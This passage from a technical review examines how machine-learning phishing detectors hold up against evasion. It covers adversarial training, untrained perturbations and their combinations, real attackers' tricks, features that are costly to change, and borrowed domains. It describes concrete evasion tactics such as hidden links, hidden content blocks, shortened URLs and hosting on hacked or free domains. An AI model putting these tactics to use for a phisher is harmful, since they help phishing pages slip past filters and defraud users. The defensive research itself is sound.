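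They saw the same pattern when they combined the scores for text, links and headers. With the false positive rate fixed at 1%, a model trained to combine the scores caught 99% of the phishing in their artificial test emails, compared with 63% for a simple weighted average. Its advantage collapsed when they tested it on kinds of email it had not been trained on.

A detector can lose much of its performance even when the new emails are similar to the old ones. In the spelling-correction study, all the legitimate emails came from employees of one company, Enron. The neural network with spelling correction wrongly flagged about 0.09% of them when the test emails came from the same period as the training emails. On Enron emails from the following months, up to 2002, the false positive rate was 5.5%, about 60 times as high. The change of period also lowered the phishing detection rate from 99.4%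 to 93.1%. No attacker caused these losses, and they are larger than most of the perturbation effects that Chiper and Ionescu measured.

Sajad also used a second collection, the CEAS 2008 emails, and presents the result as a test across domains. With 20% of characters corrupted, accuracy was 95.7% for his method and 67.6% for ordinary training. However, he trained new models on CEAS before testing them on it, so the result shows that the method works on two collections but doesn't show that a model trained on one can protect users who receive different emails.

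Many of the test emails are not phishing. Ismail and colleagues found that in seven old collections often used for this research, including Enron, CEAS and SpamAssassin, the positive label means spam. These seven supply about 87% of the emails labelled phishing in Chiper and Ionescu's data. One email that Chiper and Ionescu show as correctly detected phishing is an advertisement for earning money at home, with a phone number to call. Ahmed and Pourmoafi's training data include four of the seven collections.

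A classifier trained on such labels learns to separate unwanted email from wanted email, so a robustness test measures whether it still recognises misspelt advertisements. Users may not mind if an advertisement goes to the phishing folder, but an organisation that investigates every phishing alert will. One version of Ismail and colleagues' system counted any email that did not look legitimate as evidence of phishing, and it flagged 93.9% of real spam emails held out from training as phishing. Using the model's separate estimate for phishing instead reduced the figure to 3.6%.

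## Perturbations the training set did not contain

Nearly all of the gains from retraining so far were measured on the same kinds of perturbation used in training. Adversarial training lowers the detector's loss on the perturbations that the developer samples, but it does not guarantee lower loss on any others. Two detectors can classify every training page the same way, altered or not, and still disagree about a page altered in a different way.

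Suppose a developer trains on phishing pages with 50 hidden links and, separately, on phishing pages with shortened URLs. Write $A_{50}(x)$ for page $x$ with the links and $B(x)$ for the page with the shortened URL. An attacker can go beyond this training data in three ways:

- A larger dose of a known perturbation, such as $A_{280}(x)$, the page with 280 hidden links.
- A new combination of known perturbations, $A_{50}(B(x))$.
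- A new kind of perturbation, $C(x)$, for example encoding the page's source code.

### A larger dose

The effect of a larger perturbation depends on the type of model. A decision tree whose highest threshold for the number of links is 40 treats 50 links and 5,000 links the same way. A logistic regression's score keeps changing with every link the attacker adds. A neural network's score can level off or keep changing.

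The evidence from emails is favourable but limited. The model that Sajad trained on typos kept most of its accuracy when he doubled the share of altered characters. Chiper and Ionescu tested only lighter perturbation than their training data contained, so their results don't show how a model handles heavier perturbation than it was trained on.

Adding more hidden links to a phishing page helped the attacker in a 2022 contest for evading machine-learning detectors. The organisers supplied ten phishing pages and eight detectors that examine only the HTML and return a probability of phishing. Yuan and colleagues added 50 hidden links to each page without first querying the detectors. Two of the detectors became less certain, by 17.5% on average, but still flagged most pages. On one page, their probability fell from 0.90 to 0.43, and with 280 links it fell below 0.2. A slightly different version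 of the hidden link also fooled another detector. The detectors are black boxes, so it is unclear whether their training data included hidden links.

### A new combination

Suppose a phishing page scores 2 points above the detector's threshold, and adding hidden links and shortening the URL each lower its score by 1.5. The detector still catches the page after either change alone, so copies with only one change add little to the training loss. Both changes together lower the score by 3 points, so the detector misses the page.

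The detectors in *Multi-SpacePhish* behaved similarly. The table gives detection rates for detectors that used all 57 features when Yuan and colleagues changed the URL, the links, or both.

| Detector and dataset | No change | URL only | Links only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Zenodo | 98% | 82% | 95% | 32% |
| Logistic regression, DeltaPhish | 86% | 47% | 81% | 36% |
| Random forest, DeltaPhish | 95% | 90% | 92% | 77% |
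| Neural network, DeltaPhish | 95% | 88% | 93% | 84% |
| Random forest, Zenodo | 97% | 98% | 94% | 94% |

On Zenodo, the logistic regression lost 16 points to one change and 3 to the other, but 66 to both. On DeltaPhish, the random forest lost 5 and 3 points to the single changes and 18 to both, while on Zenodo the combination did it no extra damage. None of these detectors had adversarial training, so the table doesn't show how a retrained one would respond. But a developer who tests each perturbation separately can badly underestimate the damage from combining them, and would have little reason to add the combination to the training data.

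*Multi-SpacePhish* reports, as its headline result, that the detection rate falls from 0.95 to 0 when an attacker perturbs the page and the features together. This is weaker evidence about combinations than it sounds. One of the attacks behind it added a large block of hidden content to the page and long text inside the detector. On DeltaPhish, the hidden content alone had already reduced the HTML-only random forest's detection rate from 95% to 0, so the second change could not lower it further. The attacker would also need write access to the detector.

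Other combinations were useless to the attacker or made phishing easier to detect. Some pairs of page edits raised the detection rate of an HTML-only neural network from 79% to 100%. Attacks that altered both the feature extraction and the model's input, which require the deepest access, mostly had little effect.

Combining edits mainly let one attack work on more of the eight contest detectors. The hidden content alone lowered the phishing probability of four detectors by 0.35 to 0.89 and did not lower that of the other four. When Yuan and colleagues also deleted the page's form, all eight probabilities fell. But a page without a form can't collect passwords, so only an attacker who can delete the form inside the detector could use both edits together.

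### A new kind

The effect of a new kind of edit can be hard to predict. In the same study, Yuan and colleagues tested ten edits that don't change how a page looks on the HTML-only random forest for DeltaPhish, which caught 95% of unedited pages. It still caught 88% to 100% after seven of the edits, but only 81%, 44% and 0% after the other three. A developer could have trained on nine of the ten edits and still been unprepared for the large block of hidden content. An ordinary phisher can't tell in advance which edit will work, but anyone who puts up many pages can try them all.

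Few phishing studies train on one kind of perturbation and test on another. Sajad's comparison of typos and gradient steps does so, although he presents it as a comparison of training methods. On the most heavily misspelt emails, training on gradient steps alone gave about a sixth of the gain from training on typos. Sajad also cites research suggesting that adversarial training improves a language model's resistance to diverse kinds of attack, but his own figures support this only weakly.

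A detector trained on one kind of edit can still miss that edit when it is applied to a new item. Imitations of brands missing from the training data fooled URL detectors almost as often after retraining as before.

### Generated emails against four attacks

Developers can also widen the training data without choosing any perturbations. In *PEEK*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) used a language model to write new phishing emails for training, then tested the detectors against four programs that alter text. DeepWordBug and Pruthi change characters, while TextFooler and PWWS replace words with others of similar meaning. The researchers added no output from these programs to the new emails, so all four kinds of perturbation were new to the detectors.

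*PEEK* uses the term "adversarial training" for a contest between two models. A generator, Llama 3.1, writes emails, and a second network tries to tell them from real phishing. The researchers started from 13,800 real phishing emails. ChatGPT then discarded any generated email that it didn't classify as phishing, and 84.8% passed, against 21.4% for Llama without further training. The program also looked for unusual emails among the results and fed their topics back into the generator's instructions, which added subjects such as failed parcel deliveries and university accounts. ChatGPT may also have discarded the most deceptive emails because it failed to recognise them as phishing.

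The table shows the attack success rate before and after three email detectors trained on the new emails.

| Attack | SQ | ALBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 90% → 20% | 96% → 50% | 44% → 20% |
| PWWS | 74% → 39% | 85% → 65% | 31% → 28% |
| DeepWordBug | 37% → 19% | 67% → 41% | 15% → 9% |
| Pruthi | 19% → 4% | 52% → 11% | 3% → 1% |

The rate fell in all twelve cases, which is encouraging, but the three detectors were only 32%, 54% and 54% accurate on unaltered emails before training. Afterwards they were 88% to 91% accurate, so much of the improvement may simply come from having been trained on similar emails. RoBERTa, which was the hardest to fool at the start, gained only 3 points against PWWS.

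Chen and colleagues also chose a separate learning rate (how far each training step moves the model) for each attack. A developer has to defend against all four attacks with the same detector and doesn't know which one is coming, so the figures are probably somewhat too good. They state in their summary that detectors keep 70% accuracy under attack, but ALBERT was only 31% accurate under PWWS.

They compared their emails with two other sets of machine-made phishing emails. Gholampour and Verma, who also published the 275 altered emails in Ahmed and Pourmoafi's test, made the first set, IWSPA_2023, with perturbation tools including TextFooler. A language model wrote the second set, DeepAI, from prompts. The table gives the attack success rates against RoBERTa after training on each.

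| Training emails | Clean accuracy | DeepWordBug | Pruthi | TextFooler | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IWSPA_2023 | 83–86% | 27% | 4% | 69% | 71% |
| DeepAI | 42–58% | 33% | 8% | 58% | 68% |
| PEEK | 90–91% | 9% | 1% | 20% | 28% |

Training on emails from perturbation tools gave little protection here, even against one of those tools. Training on the PEEK emails worked much better, plausibly because their generator had learned from the same collections of real phishing that supplied the test set. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of variety in the training emails.

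ALBERT is an apparent exception. It resisted three of the four attacks better after training on IWSPA_2023 than after training on the PEEK emails, but its clean accuracy was 59% and its F1 score 0.74. If 59% of the test emails are phishing, a detector that flags every email gets the same scores, since $2 \times 0.59 / (1 + 0.59) = 0.74$. ALBERT may therefore have been hard to evade only because it flagged nearly every email, which would make it useless as a filter.

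### Training on several kinds at once

The obvious response is to train on every kind of perturbation the developer can think of. With $K$ kinds, each with its own set $\mathcal{S}_k$ of allowed changes, the developer can minimise either the worst loss or the average loss:

$$\max_{k}\,\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}_k} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\,\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}_k} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

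The worst-loss version prepares the model for an attacker who picks the most damaging kind of perturbation. The average loss can stay low even when the model does badly on one kind, if it does well on the others.

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that, in a simple statistical setting, a model must give up some resistance to one kind of perturbation to gain resistance to another. In their experiments on images, networks trained on several kinds at once resisted each kind less well than a network trained on that kind alone.

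Phishing detectors can face the same conflict. The two-feature detector described earlier could resist either of two changes, but not both without flagging most legitimate pages. *PhishLang* is a more hopeful case. After its developers defended it against 15 edits, its detection rates were higher than before the attacks in every category of page except the one with behavioural JavaScript. But the parser removed most of those edits before they reached the model, so the model had to learn far fewer kinds of edit.

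Developers may also hope that crude, unrealisable examples cover many real attacks at once. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023) tested this on text classification, botnet detection and malware detection in *On the Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. Unrealistic examples sometimes protected a model as well as realistic ones and sometimes helped only a little. The later result on URL features was also favourable, since training without the 14 relations between features helped against attacks that obeyed them.

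According to *Phantomware* (2026), a more recent paper on malware, published results indicate that training on a greater diversity of attacks doesn't bring robustness against unknown future variants. Malware detectors examine program files, which attackers can alter in different ways from web pages, but the reasoning applies to phishing too, because training data that includes many kinds of edit can still omit the one an attacker uses.

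### What real attackers change

How much this matters depends on what phishers do. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues examined phishing pages that got past a security company's detector, which compares how pages look. The detector missed more than 9,000 pages in one month. The researchers identified 100 from July 2022 that used evasion tricks such as blurry logos and added background patterns. Most people would notice some of these changes.

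These differ from most laboratory perturbations, which are hidden in the source code or generated by a program that queries the detector. Training on pages with hidden links would not prepare an appearance-based detector for a blurry logo.

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, tested whether such pages still fool people. They asked 470 participants in the United States to each judge screenshots of 15 web pages from 15 well-known brands. Half saw ordinary phishing pages among the legitimate ones. The other half saw pages that had evaded a detector, some from the researchers' laboratory and some from the 100 real ones.

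| Phishing pages | Share that participants recognised |
|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 51% |
| Laboratory, typos added | 85% |
| Laboratory, other changes (images in the footer, visible password, new background) | 50–56% |
| Real pages that evaded the company's detector | 63% |

The difference between real evasive pages and unperturbed ones was statistically significant. The three laboratory changes other than typos made no significant difference, and participants rarely noticed them. Only three of 89 coded comments on pages with a new background mentioned the background, whereas 74% of comments on pages with typos mentioned the typos.

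The comparison between real and laboratory pages is imperfect because the laboratory pages came from a 2018 dataset and evaded a random forest that uses HTML features, while the real pages were newer, covered only eight of the brands and evaded a different type of detector. The participants also knew they were looking for phishing, so people would probably recognise fewer pages in everyday use.

The typo result matters for choosing training data because email researchers study altered characters more than any other perturbation. Typos make a phishing page fool fewer visitors, but they can still help the phisher if they help the page evade detection. The laboratory's random forest caught 98% of ordinary phishing pages, and 49% of people's judgements of such pages were wrong. About $0.02 \times 0.49$, or 1%, of ordinary pages would therefore both evade the detector and fool a visitor. A page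 with typos fools only 15% of visitors, so it does better than an ordinary page if it evades the detector more than about 7% of the time. Against a weaker detector, typos would be a bad choice. These figures are for web pages, and readers may tolerate more mistakes in an email.

### Is regular retraining enough?

A developer might reply that the training set need not be complete, since they can retrain the detector whenever a new attack appears. There is a good economic argument for this. Yuan and colleagues point out in *Multi-SpacePhish* that an attacker who reverse-engineers a detector can lose the whole investment when the developer retrains it. In one earlier attack, reverse-engineering an in-browser detector took more than 24 hours of queries. Phishing depends on cheap attempts, and even a page that evades the detector works only briefly before blocklists include it.

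The argument is weaker against perturbations that need no such work. Shortening a URL and adding a few hidden links takes minutes, so an attacker loses almost nothing when the edits stop working. The developer has to find and label the new pages, then retrain and release the model. To take invented numbers, if a new kind of evasion appeared every 60 days and each update took 14, the detector would be exposed 23% of the time. That share depends only on the ratio of the two periods, and attackers control how often new evasions appear.

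Finding the new pages is the hardest step, because a page that evades the detector doesn't raise an alert. The developer learns of it through users, other scanners or manual checks. Some kinds of page are also rare, as the PhishLang developers found when they looked for more pages with behavioural JavaScript.

Once developers understand a new trick, they don't need many real examples to train a detector against it. They can write a function that applies the trick to every phishing item they already have, much as Ismail and colleagues do in the test with twelve transformations. Regular retraining therefore defends well against tricks that many phishers copy from each other, but poorly against the first phisher to use a trick.

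Some changes can't be turned into useful training copies. A phisher who moves a page to an established hosting service gets an old domain with a good reputation without editing the page. If the developer labels training copies with these domain features as phishing, the detector may learn to flag the service's legitimate customers.

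## Choosing features that attackers cannot cheaply change

A developer who can't foresee every perturbation can make many of them ineffective by building the detector on features that are hard for attackers to change. Even an attacker who knows exactly what the detector measures may then be unable to change those features enough to evade it.

Changing a feature can take money, time and effort, and it can also make the attack less convincing. For example, an attacker can easily delete the bank's name from a fake bank page, but fewer visitors will then believe it.

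### The price of each kind of feature

*Know Your Phish* (Marchal, Saari and colleagues, 2015) separates the parts of a page that a phisher can set freely from those where the choice is limited. In the address login.northbank.co.uk/account, whoever owns northbank.co.uk can replace "login" and "account" with any text at no cost, but only one party can hold the registered domain, northbank.co.uk, at a time. The table applies this distinction to the usual groups of features.

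| Features | What the attacker has to do | Effect on the deception |
|---|---|---|
| URL wording outside the registered domain | Type a different address | Little or none |
| Registered domain name | Buy another name, for about $12 a year | A name unlike the brand's is less convincing |
| HTML structure | Add hidden elements or rewrite code | None, as long as the login form stays |
| Certificate | Request a free one | Helps, because browsers warn about pages without one |
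| Domain age and registration | Buy early and wait, or take over an old domain | None |
| DNS records and traffic | Attract visitors and links for months, or use somebody else's domain | None |
| Links to the imitated brand | Add hidden links, or copy the brand's images and pages | None, if the copies work |
| Sender reputation | Build up a sending history, or use a hijacked account | The address usually doesn't match the brand |

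A certificate only proves that whoever requested it controls the domain, so phishers can easily exploit a detector that treats HTTPS as a sign that a site is legitimate.

A phisher can let domains age without paying more for each one, because a year's registration covers the waiting period. A phisher who uses ten domains a day and wants each to be 90 days old needs a stock of 900, which ties up $10,800 at $12 each. The main risk is that the owner of the imitated brand notices a look-alike name while it sits unused.

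Links to the brand are also easier to change than they seem, because a phisher who can't control the bank's server can still choose whether to link to it.

An attacker can pass SPF, DKIM and DMARC by sending email from their own domain, because these standards check whether the sender is authorized to use the domain, not whether the sender is honest. Forging a bank's address is much harder. An attacker who hijacks a mailbox passes all three checks and also benefits from its owner's reputation.

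Two kinds of feature can be hard for an attacker to fake. One is a domain's history, such as its age, traffic and sending record. The other is the match between the domain name and the brand that the site owner or email sender claims to represent. A phisher can't get a perfect match while the brand keeps its own domain.

### Selecting for accuracy alone

Developers often reduce the number of features, which speeds up the detector. They usually choose which features to keep based only on how well those features separate phishing from legitimate pages. Zabihimayvan and Doran (2019), in *Fuzzy Rough Set Feature Selection to Enhance Phishing Attack Detection*, applied such a method to three public datasets and selected nine "universal" features. They then trained classifiers on 14,000 other websites. The best F1 score was about 93% with the nine features, compared with 95% with larger sets.

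Zabihimayvan and Doran's nine features include the URL's length, dashes and subdomains, and the shares of links and images that come from other sites. A phisher can change every one of them by editing the URL or the page. Domain age and traffic are missing because the third dataset lacked them, although the method selected both in the two datasets that had them. Zabihimayvan and Doran conclude that features from outside services add little, but they compare results across datasets that also differ in other ways. They also describe the nine features as robust to "zero-day" attacks, meaning phishing sites that no blocklist contains yet, but this is different from resistance to evasion.

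A short feature list can make evasion easier even if all its features are equally hard to change. Suppose a spam filter flags any email that scores at least 5, and a spam email scores 10. If ten words contribute 1 point each, the spammer has to change six of them. If the developer keeps only two words, worth 5 points each, the spammer has to change only two. Both filters may have the same clean accuracy.

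### Adding resistance to the objective

Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, changed the selection method so that it also counts how hard the resulting classifier is to evade. They choose the set of features that maximises

$$G(\theta) + \lambda\, S(\theta) \qquad \text{with} \quad \sum_k \theta_k = m$$

Here $\theta$ is a list of ones and zeros that marks which features the classifier uses, and $m$ is the number of features to keep. $G$ is the classifier's accuracy on unperturbed items, $S$ is its resistance to evasion, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to $S$.

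To measure $S$, the program attacks the classifier. For each malicious item $x$, it looks for the nearest item that the classifier would accept:

$$x^* = \arg\min_{x'} c(x', x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(x') < 0$$

The function $g$ is the classifier's score, which is negative for items it classifies as legitimate, and $c(x^*, x)$ is the distance between the items $x^*$ and $x$. If the features record which words an email contains, $c$ can be the number of changed words. $S$ is the average of $c(x^*, x)$ over all malicious items, so with this distance $S = 4$ means a spammer has to change four words on average.

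There are too many possible sets of features to try them all, so the search builds one step by step:

1. Start with an empty set.
2. Add each unused feature in turn, train a classifier on the enlarged set, and measure $G$ and $S$ on data left out of the training.
3. Divide $\lambda$ by the largest $S$ found in this round, so that the resistance term doesn't grow with the number of features.
4. Keep the feature with the highest total and repeat until the set has $m$ features.

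Suppose one candidate feature gives 97% accuracy and forces an attacker to change three words, while another gives 96% and forces four changes. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the rescaled weight is $0.5/4 = 0.125$. The totals are $0.97 + 0.375 = 1.345$ and $0.96 + 0.5 = 1.46$, so the search picks the second feature. A search based only on accuracy would pick the first. The search can also run backwards, starting with all the features and removing one at a time.

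The attack in step 2 is easy to compute for a linear classifier. If $c$ is the squared straight-line distance, the nearest point on the boundary is $x - g(x)\,w/\lVert w \rVert^2$, where $w$ is the list of weights. For other classifiers, Zhang and colleagues follow the gradient from two starting points, the malicious item itself and the nearest legitimate one, and keep the closer solution. Random forests, which are common in phishing detection, have no usable gradient, so the developer would need to substitute a slower search.

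The method takes a lot of computation. Choosing 100 features out of 500 means testing 45,050 sets, and each set requires its own training and simulated attacks. Phishing detectors usually have far fewer features. For example, choosing 20 of the 57 in *SpacePhish* would mean testing only 950 sets.

### Results on spam and PDF files

Zhang and colleagues first tested the method on spam from a 2007 email collection, using 500 words as features. In each of five runs, they trained a linear classifier on 2,500 emails and tested it on another 2,500. The simulated spammer could change up to 20 words per email, by misspelling suspicious words or adding harmless ones. They ran the test with a spammer who knew the classifier exactly, and again with one who knew only which words it used and trained a substitute classifier on 500 emails.

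Without an attack, ordinary selection and the new method showed no statistically significant difference. Under attack, the new method detected significantly more spam in every comparison, at a false positive rate of 1%. However, a spammer who changed 20 words could still evade the classifier almost every time, even with only the substitute.

Zhang and colleagues had already used ordinary feature selection to cut more than 20,000 words to these 500, based on how much information each gave about an email's class. They report that this didn't reduce accuracy much, but it may have removed words that would have made the filter harder to evade.

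Across 200 classifiers, how evenly the weights were spread over the features had almost no correlation with the number of changes an attacker needed. Earlier researchers had suggested that a linear classifier with evenly spread weights is hard to evade, which would have let developers estimate robustness without simulating an attack.

The second test used counts of 114 keywords that describe the objects inside a PDF file. An attacker can easily add objects to a malicious PDF but can't remove them without risking damage to the file, so the simulated attacker could only raise the counts. The new method again did better on average, but the results varied much more between runs. Only a few of the differences were significant when the attacker knew the classifier exactly. When the attacker used a substitute classifier, the improvement was significant for sets of 23, 46 and 68 features once the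 attacker could add more than about three keywords.

In this test, the search mostly picked features with higher values in malicious files than in legitimate ones. An attacker who can only add to a file can't lower those values. Many web-page edits have the same limit. For example, a phisher can add any number of hidden links but can't remove the password field.

Neither experiment used phishing data, and both measured distance as if every change were equally hard for an attacker to make. The developer of a phishing detector would have to weight each feature by how hard it is to change. Otherwise, adding one hidden link would count as much as making a domain look ten years old.

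### Building on what phishers don't control

Marchal and colleagues designed their features by reasoning about phishers instead of searching for them. They computed 212 features, most of which separate the parts of a page that the phisher controls from the parts the phisher doesn't. For instance, they calculated average URL length separately for links within the site and links to other sites.

A group of 66 features measures whether different parts of a page use the same words. The program splits each part, such as the title or the registered domain, into words of at least three letters and records how often each occurs. It then compares two parts $P$ and $Q$ by their Hellinger distance:

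$$H(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x \left(\sqrt{P(x)} - \sqrt{Q(x)}\right)^2}$$

The distance is 0 if the two parts use the same words equally often and 1 if they have no words in common. For a page titled "Northbank login" on the bank's own domain, northbank.co.uk, the distance between the title and the domain is 0.54. If a phisher puts the same page on a hacked bakery site, bluebakery.co.uk, the distance is 1. Writing "northbank" elsewhere in the address doesn't reduce it, because the program treats the registered domain separately. The phisher could lower the distance to 0.71 at little cost by buying northbank-secure.co.uk, but the new domain would have no history.

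Marchal and colleagues trained a classifier on 4,531 legitimate and 1,036 phishing pages from the summer of 2015. The table shows its results on 1,216 later phishing pages and 100,000 legitimate pages in English, using each feature group alone and all features together.

| Features | Number | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| URL properties (length, dots, domain's popularity rank) | 106 | 96.1% | 0.2% |
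| Consistency of words between parts of the page | 66 | 85.8% | 0.2% |
| Use of the domain's name in the page | 22 | 60.1% | 1.7% |
| Registered domains among links and redirects | 13 | 50.2% | 1.5% |
| Counts of words, input fields, images and frames | 5 | 26.0% | 0.8% |
| The three middle groups together | 101 | 84.7% | 0.2% |
| All features | 212 | 95.8% | 0.05% |

The URL features alone caught as much phishing as the full set, but adding the others cut false alarms to roughly a fifth. The three middle groups, which describe the relations between a page, its links and its domain, caught 84.7% without the URL group. That figure is more useful to a developer worried about shortened URLs and rewritten paths.

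The researchers argue that the system is resilient to adaptive attackers, but they did not test this with an attack. They found that some of the phishing pages already used evasion tricks, such as very little text, and that a single trick didn't affect performance. The detector was weaker on URLs with an IP address instead of a domain name, catching 19 of 25, because such an address has no words to compare. They also expect a phisher could mislead it by spelling the brand differently in each part of the page. Visitors might notice this, as they noticed typos in the screenshot study by Yuan, Hao and colleagues.

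More than half of the legitimate pages the detector wrongly flagged had domain names that it split badly, such as several words run together, an abbreviation, or a short name with digits. A second program reduced these errors by searching the web for a page's most characteristic words and accepting the page as legitimate if its domain was among the results. Otherwise, it looked for a brand that the page might be imitating. This program cleared 39 of the 53 false alarms in the English test, and 10 of the remaining 14 matched no brand.

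The detector's first guess at the imitated brand was right for 526 of 600 phishing pages, or 88%. The published figure of 90.5% also counts as successes 17 pages that contained no hint of any brand. Such pages avoid the comparison, but the attacker must then rely entirely on the email that links to them to persuade the victim.

### Domain names as the point of comparison

*Unbiased Phishing Detection Using Domain Name Based Features* (Shirazi, 2018) also bases its features on the domain name. They include the domain's age, whether its name appears in the page title or next to the copyright sign, and how often it occurs in the page. A classifier with seven features caught 98% of phishing sites and was 97% accurate. An earlier version with 29 features had reached 93%, although on different data.

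Shirazi, Bezawada and Ray also published the work as a paper, *Kn0W Thy Doma1N Name* (2018), which addresses a problem that makes easily changed features look better than they are. Many researchers take legitimate examples from a ranking of popular websites, which lists only home pages, and phishing examples from feeds that give full addresses. A classifier can then do well just by learning that phishing URLs are longer, but this advantage disappears on the open web, where people also visit long legitimate addresses.

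The thesis reports that the classifier detected 99.7% of live phishing URLs it had not trained on. The test included only phishing sites, so it did not measure false alarms, and none of the sites were perturbed.

How hard these features are for an attacker to change depends on how the extractor reads the page. A phisher on bluebakery.co.uk could make the title and text match the domain by writing "Bluebakery" all over a fake bank page, but visitors would see it. If the extractor also counts text that the browser doesn't display, the phisher can hide the word there without visitors noticing. Normalisation therefore matters for these features too, since they are only hard to change if the detector reads the same text as the visitor.

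### Page structure without the text

SpecularNet, the detector introduced in *Phishing the Phishers with SpecularNet*, uses only the domain name and the page's structure. It reads the HTML as a tree of nested elements and keeps tag and attribute names, such as "form" or "style", but discards the text and attribute values. The researchers argue that the structure is hard to alter without spoiling the page's appearance. Phishers also build many pages from ready-made kits, so the same structures recur.

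SpecularNet was trained on about 59,000 pages from 2021. On 10,000 pages from 2023, half of them phishing, its accuracy was 93.9%, or 90.1% without the domain name. On 6,000 sites from 2026, its accuracy fell to 81.3%. Even at 93.9% accuracy, its error rates on phishing and legitimate pages average about 6%, so SpecularNet could raise far too many false alarms if it were the only detector checking every page.

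The researchers then applied attacks from *SpacePhish*. The percentages are accuracy.

| Attack | Zenodo | DeltaPhish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 90.8% |
| Simple | 94.9% | 83.7% |
| Advanced | 94.4% | 73.5% |

The attacks hardly affected the result on Zenodo, but the advanced attack lowered it by 17 points on DeltaPhish. All these percentages are consistent with a test set of 196 pages. If half of those pages were legitimate, as in the paper's other tests, the attacks couldn't have changed the verdicts on them, so the detection rate on DeltaPhish would have fallen by about 35 points.

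The argument that attackers can't easily change a page's structure is weak, because hidden elements alter the tree as much as visible ones do and visitors don't see them. SpecularNet often can't tell hidden elements from visible ones because it discards attribute values. The *SpacePhish* edits were also made to shift features that SpecularNet mostly doesn't compute, such as the share of links leading to other sites, so an attack that targeted the tree directly would be a harder test. Removing hidden elements before building the tree would be an obvious improvement.

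### Remapping the features

In *Mitigating Adversarial Gray-Box Attacks Against Phishing Detectors* (2022), Apruzzese and Subrahmanian find that gray-box attackers, who know only some things about the detector, severely degrade several existing detectors. Their defence uses operation chains, which repeatedly map the original features to new ones. For example, one step might replace the numbers of internal and external links with their ratio, and the next might combine that ratio with the length of the URL.

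A chain can make the result of an edit harder to predict, but the edit itself, such as adding a hidden link, is as easy as before. An attacker who knows that the detector counts links may not know whether one more will raise or lower the phishing score. This protection depends on keeping the chain secret, and it is weaker if the attacker can submit pages and see the verdicts. Features like domain age don't have this weakness, because an attacker can't change a domain's age just by knowing that the detector checks it.

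### Borrowed domains

The main objection to relying on features that are hard to change is that a phisher can use a domain whose history someone else has built up. Phishers can break into an established website and add a page, open an account with a free hosting service, or buy a domain that its previous owner gave up. In each case, the phishing page gets a good value for domain age, and often for traffic as well.

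Phishers have commonly used other people's domains for years. According to APWG figures that Shirazi reproduces, phishers used 195,475 domains in 2016 but had registered only 95,424 of them (49%) for the purpose. The other half presumably belonged mostly to owners of hacked sites and to hosting companies. These figures are ten years old and the mix can change quickly, since the number of domains that phishers registered had almost tripled in a year. Counting domains also understates the role of free hosting, because a service with thousands of phishing pages counts only once.

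Shirazi notes that many phishers used 000webhost.com, a free hosting service whose domain ranked high on the list of popular websites. A detector that treats a domain's popularity as evidence that a page is legitimate would rate a fake bank page hosted there as safer than many small businesses' real sites.

The three routes affect the two kinds of costly feature differently.

| Where the phishing page is | Domain history | Match between domain and brand |
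|---|---|---|
| New domain bought by the phisher | Poor | Fair, if the name contains the brand |
| Hacked website | Good | Poor |
| Free hosting service | Good | Poor, unless the customer's part of the address counts |
| Abandoned domain bought by the phisher | Good age, often little traffic | Usually poor |

A detector should therefore check both a domain's history and its name. Strict checks on history push phishers towards other people's domains, whose names don't fit the brand, while strict checks on the name push them towards new look-alike domains, which have no history. To pass both, a phisher would need an old domain that resembles the brand, and few of those are for sale.

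Free hosting can still undermine the combination of name and age if the extractor defines the site inconsistently. Suppose a phisher opens northbank-login.hostingservice.com. If the detector takes the name from the customer's part of the address but looks up the age of hostingservice.com, the page does well on both. The detector has to use one definition throughout. If each customer counts as a separate site, the phishing page has no history. If the whole service counts as one site, the name doesn't match the bank.

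The match also fails when a phisher imitates a company that hosts customers' pages under its own domain and puts the phishing page there. The search-engine check by Marchal and colleagues would probably accept the page because the domain belongs to the company.

### New sites with honest owners

Features that are hard for attackers to change are also hard for new legitimate sites to change. A bakery website that opened last week has the same domain age as many phishing sites and no more traffic. Of the 150,000 legitimate URLs in six languages that Marchal and colleagues tested, only 43.5% were on one of the million most popular domains. The rest got the same popularity value as a newly registered phishing domain, so a rule based on popularity alone would have flagged more than half of the legitimate pages.

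A domain's newness is also weak evidence of phishing. In PhishLang's live test on 42.7 million newly certified domains, about 24,600 of the flagged sites were phishing, based on manual checks, or about one in every 1,700 domains tested. Even if the detector found only one phishing site in ten, more than 99% of the domains were not phishing. Phishing would be more common among newly registered domains, because newly certified domains include old sites that renewed their certificates, but a detector that flagged every new domain would still mostly flag legitimate ones.

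Looking up a domain's history can also be slow, and it reveals which sites the user visits, because the detector has to query an outside service. Marchal and colleagues avoided both problems by storing a copy of the popularity list on the user's computer. Their program took a median of 0.9 seconds per page, not counting the time to load it.

A detector can avoid most false alarms on new sites by counting a young domain against a page only if the page also asks for a password. A new bakery's site, which has no password field, would then pass. But a new company's own login page would still look suspicious, because it has a young domain, little traffic and a password field. The main difference between it and a phishing page is that its domain name matches the name on the page.

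## Measuring the cheapest successful evasion

A developer who has chosen features that are hard for attackers to change still needs to know how much protection they give, which depends on the easiest change that gets a detected page through. Zhang and colleagues measured something similar for spam but counted every change as equally hard. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, assigned each change a difficulty and computed the easiest evasion exactly for four common classifiers on a public phishing dataset. They conclude that the features and the difficulty of changing them limit robustness, and that the choice of classifier hardly matters. Their measurements are useful but don't support the claim about classifiers.

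### A price for every change

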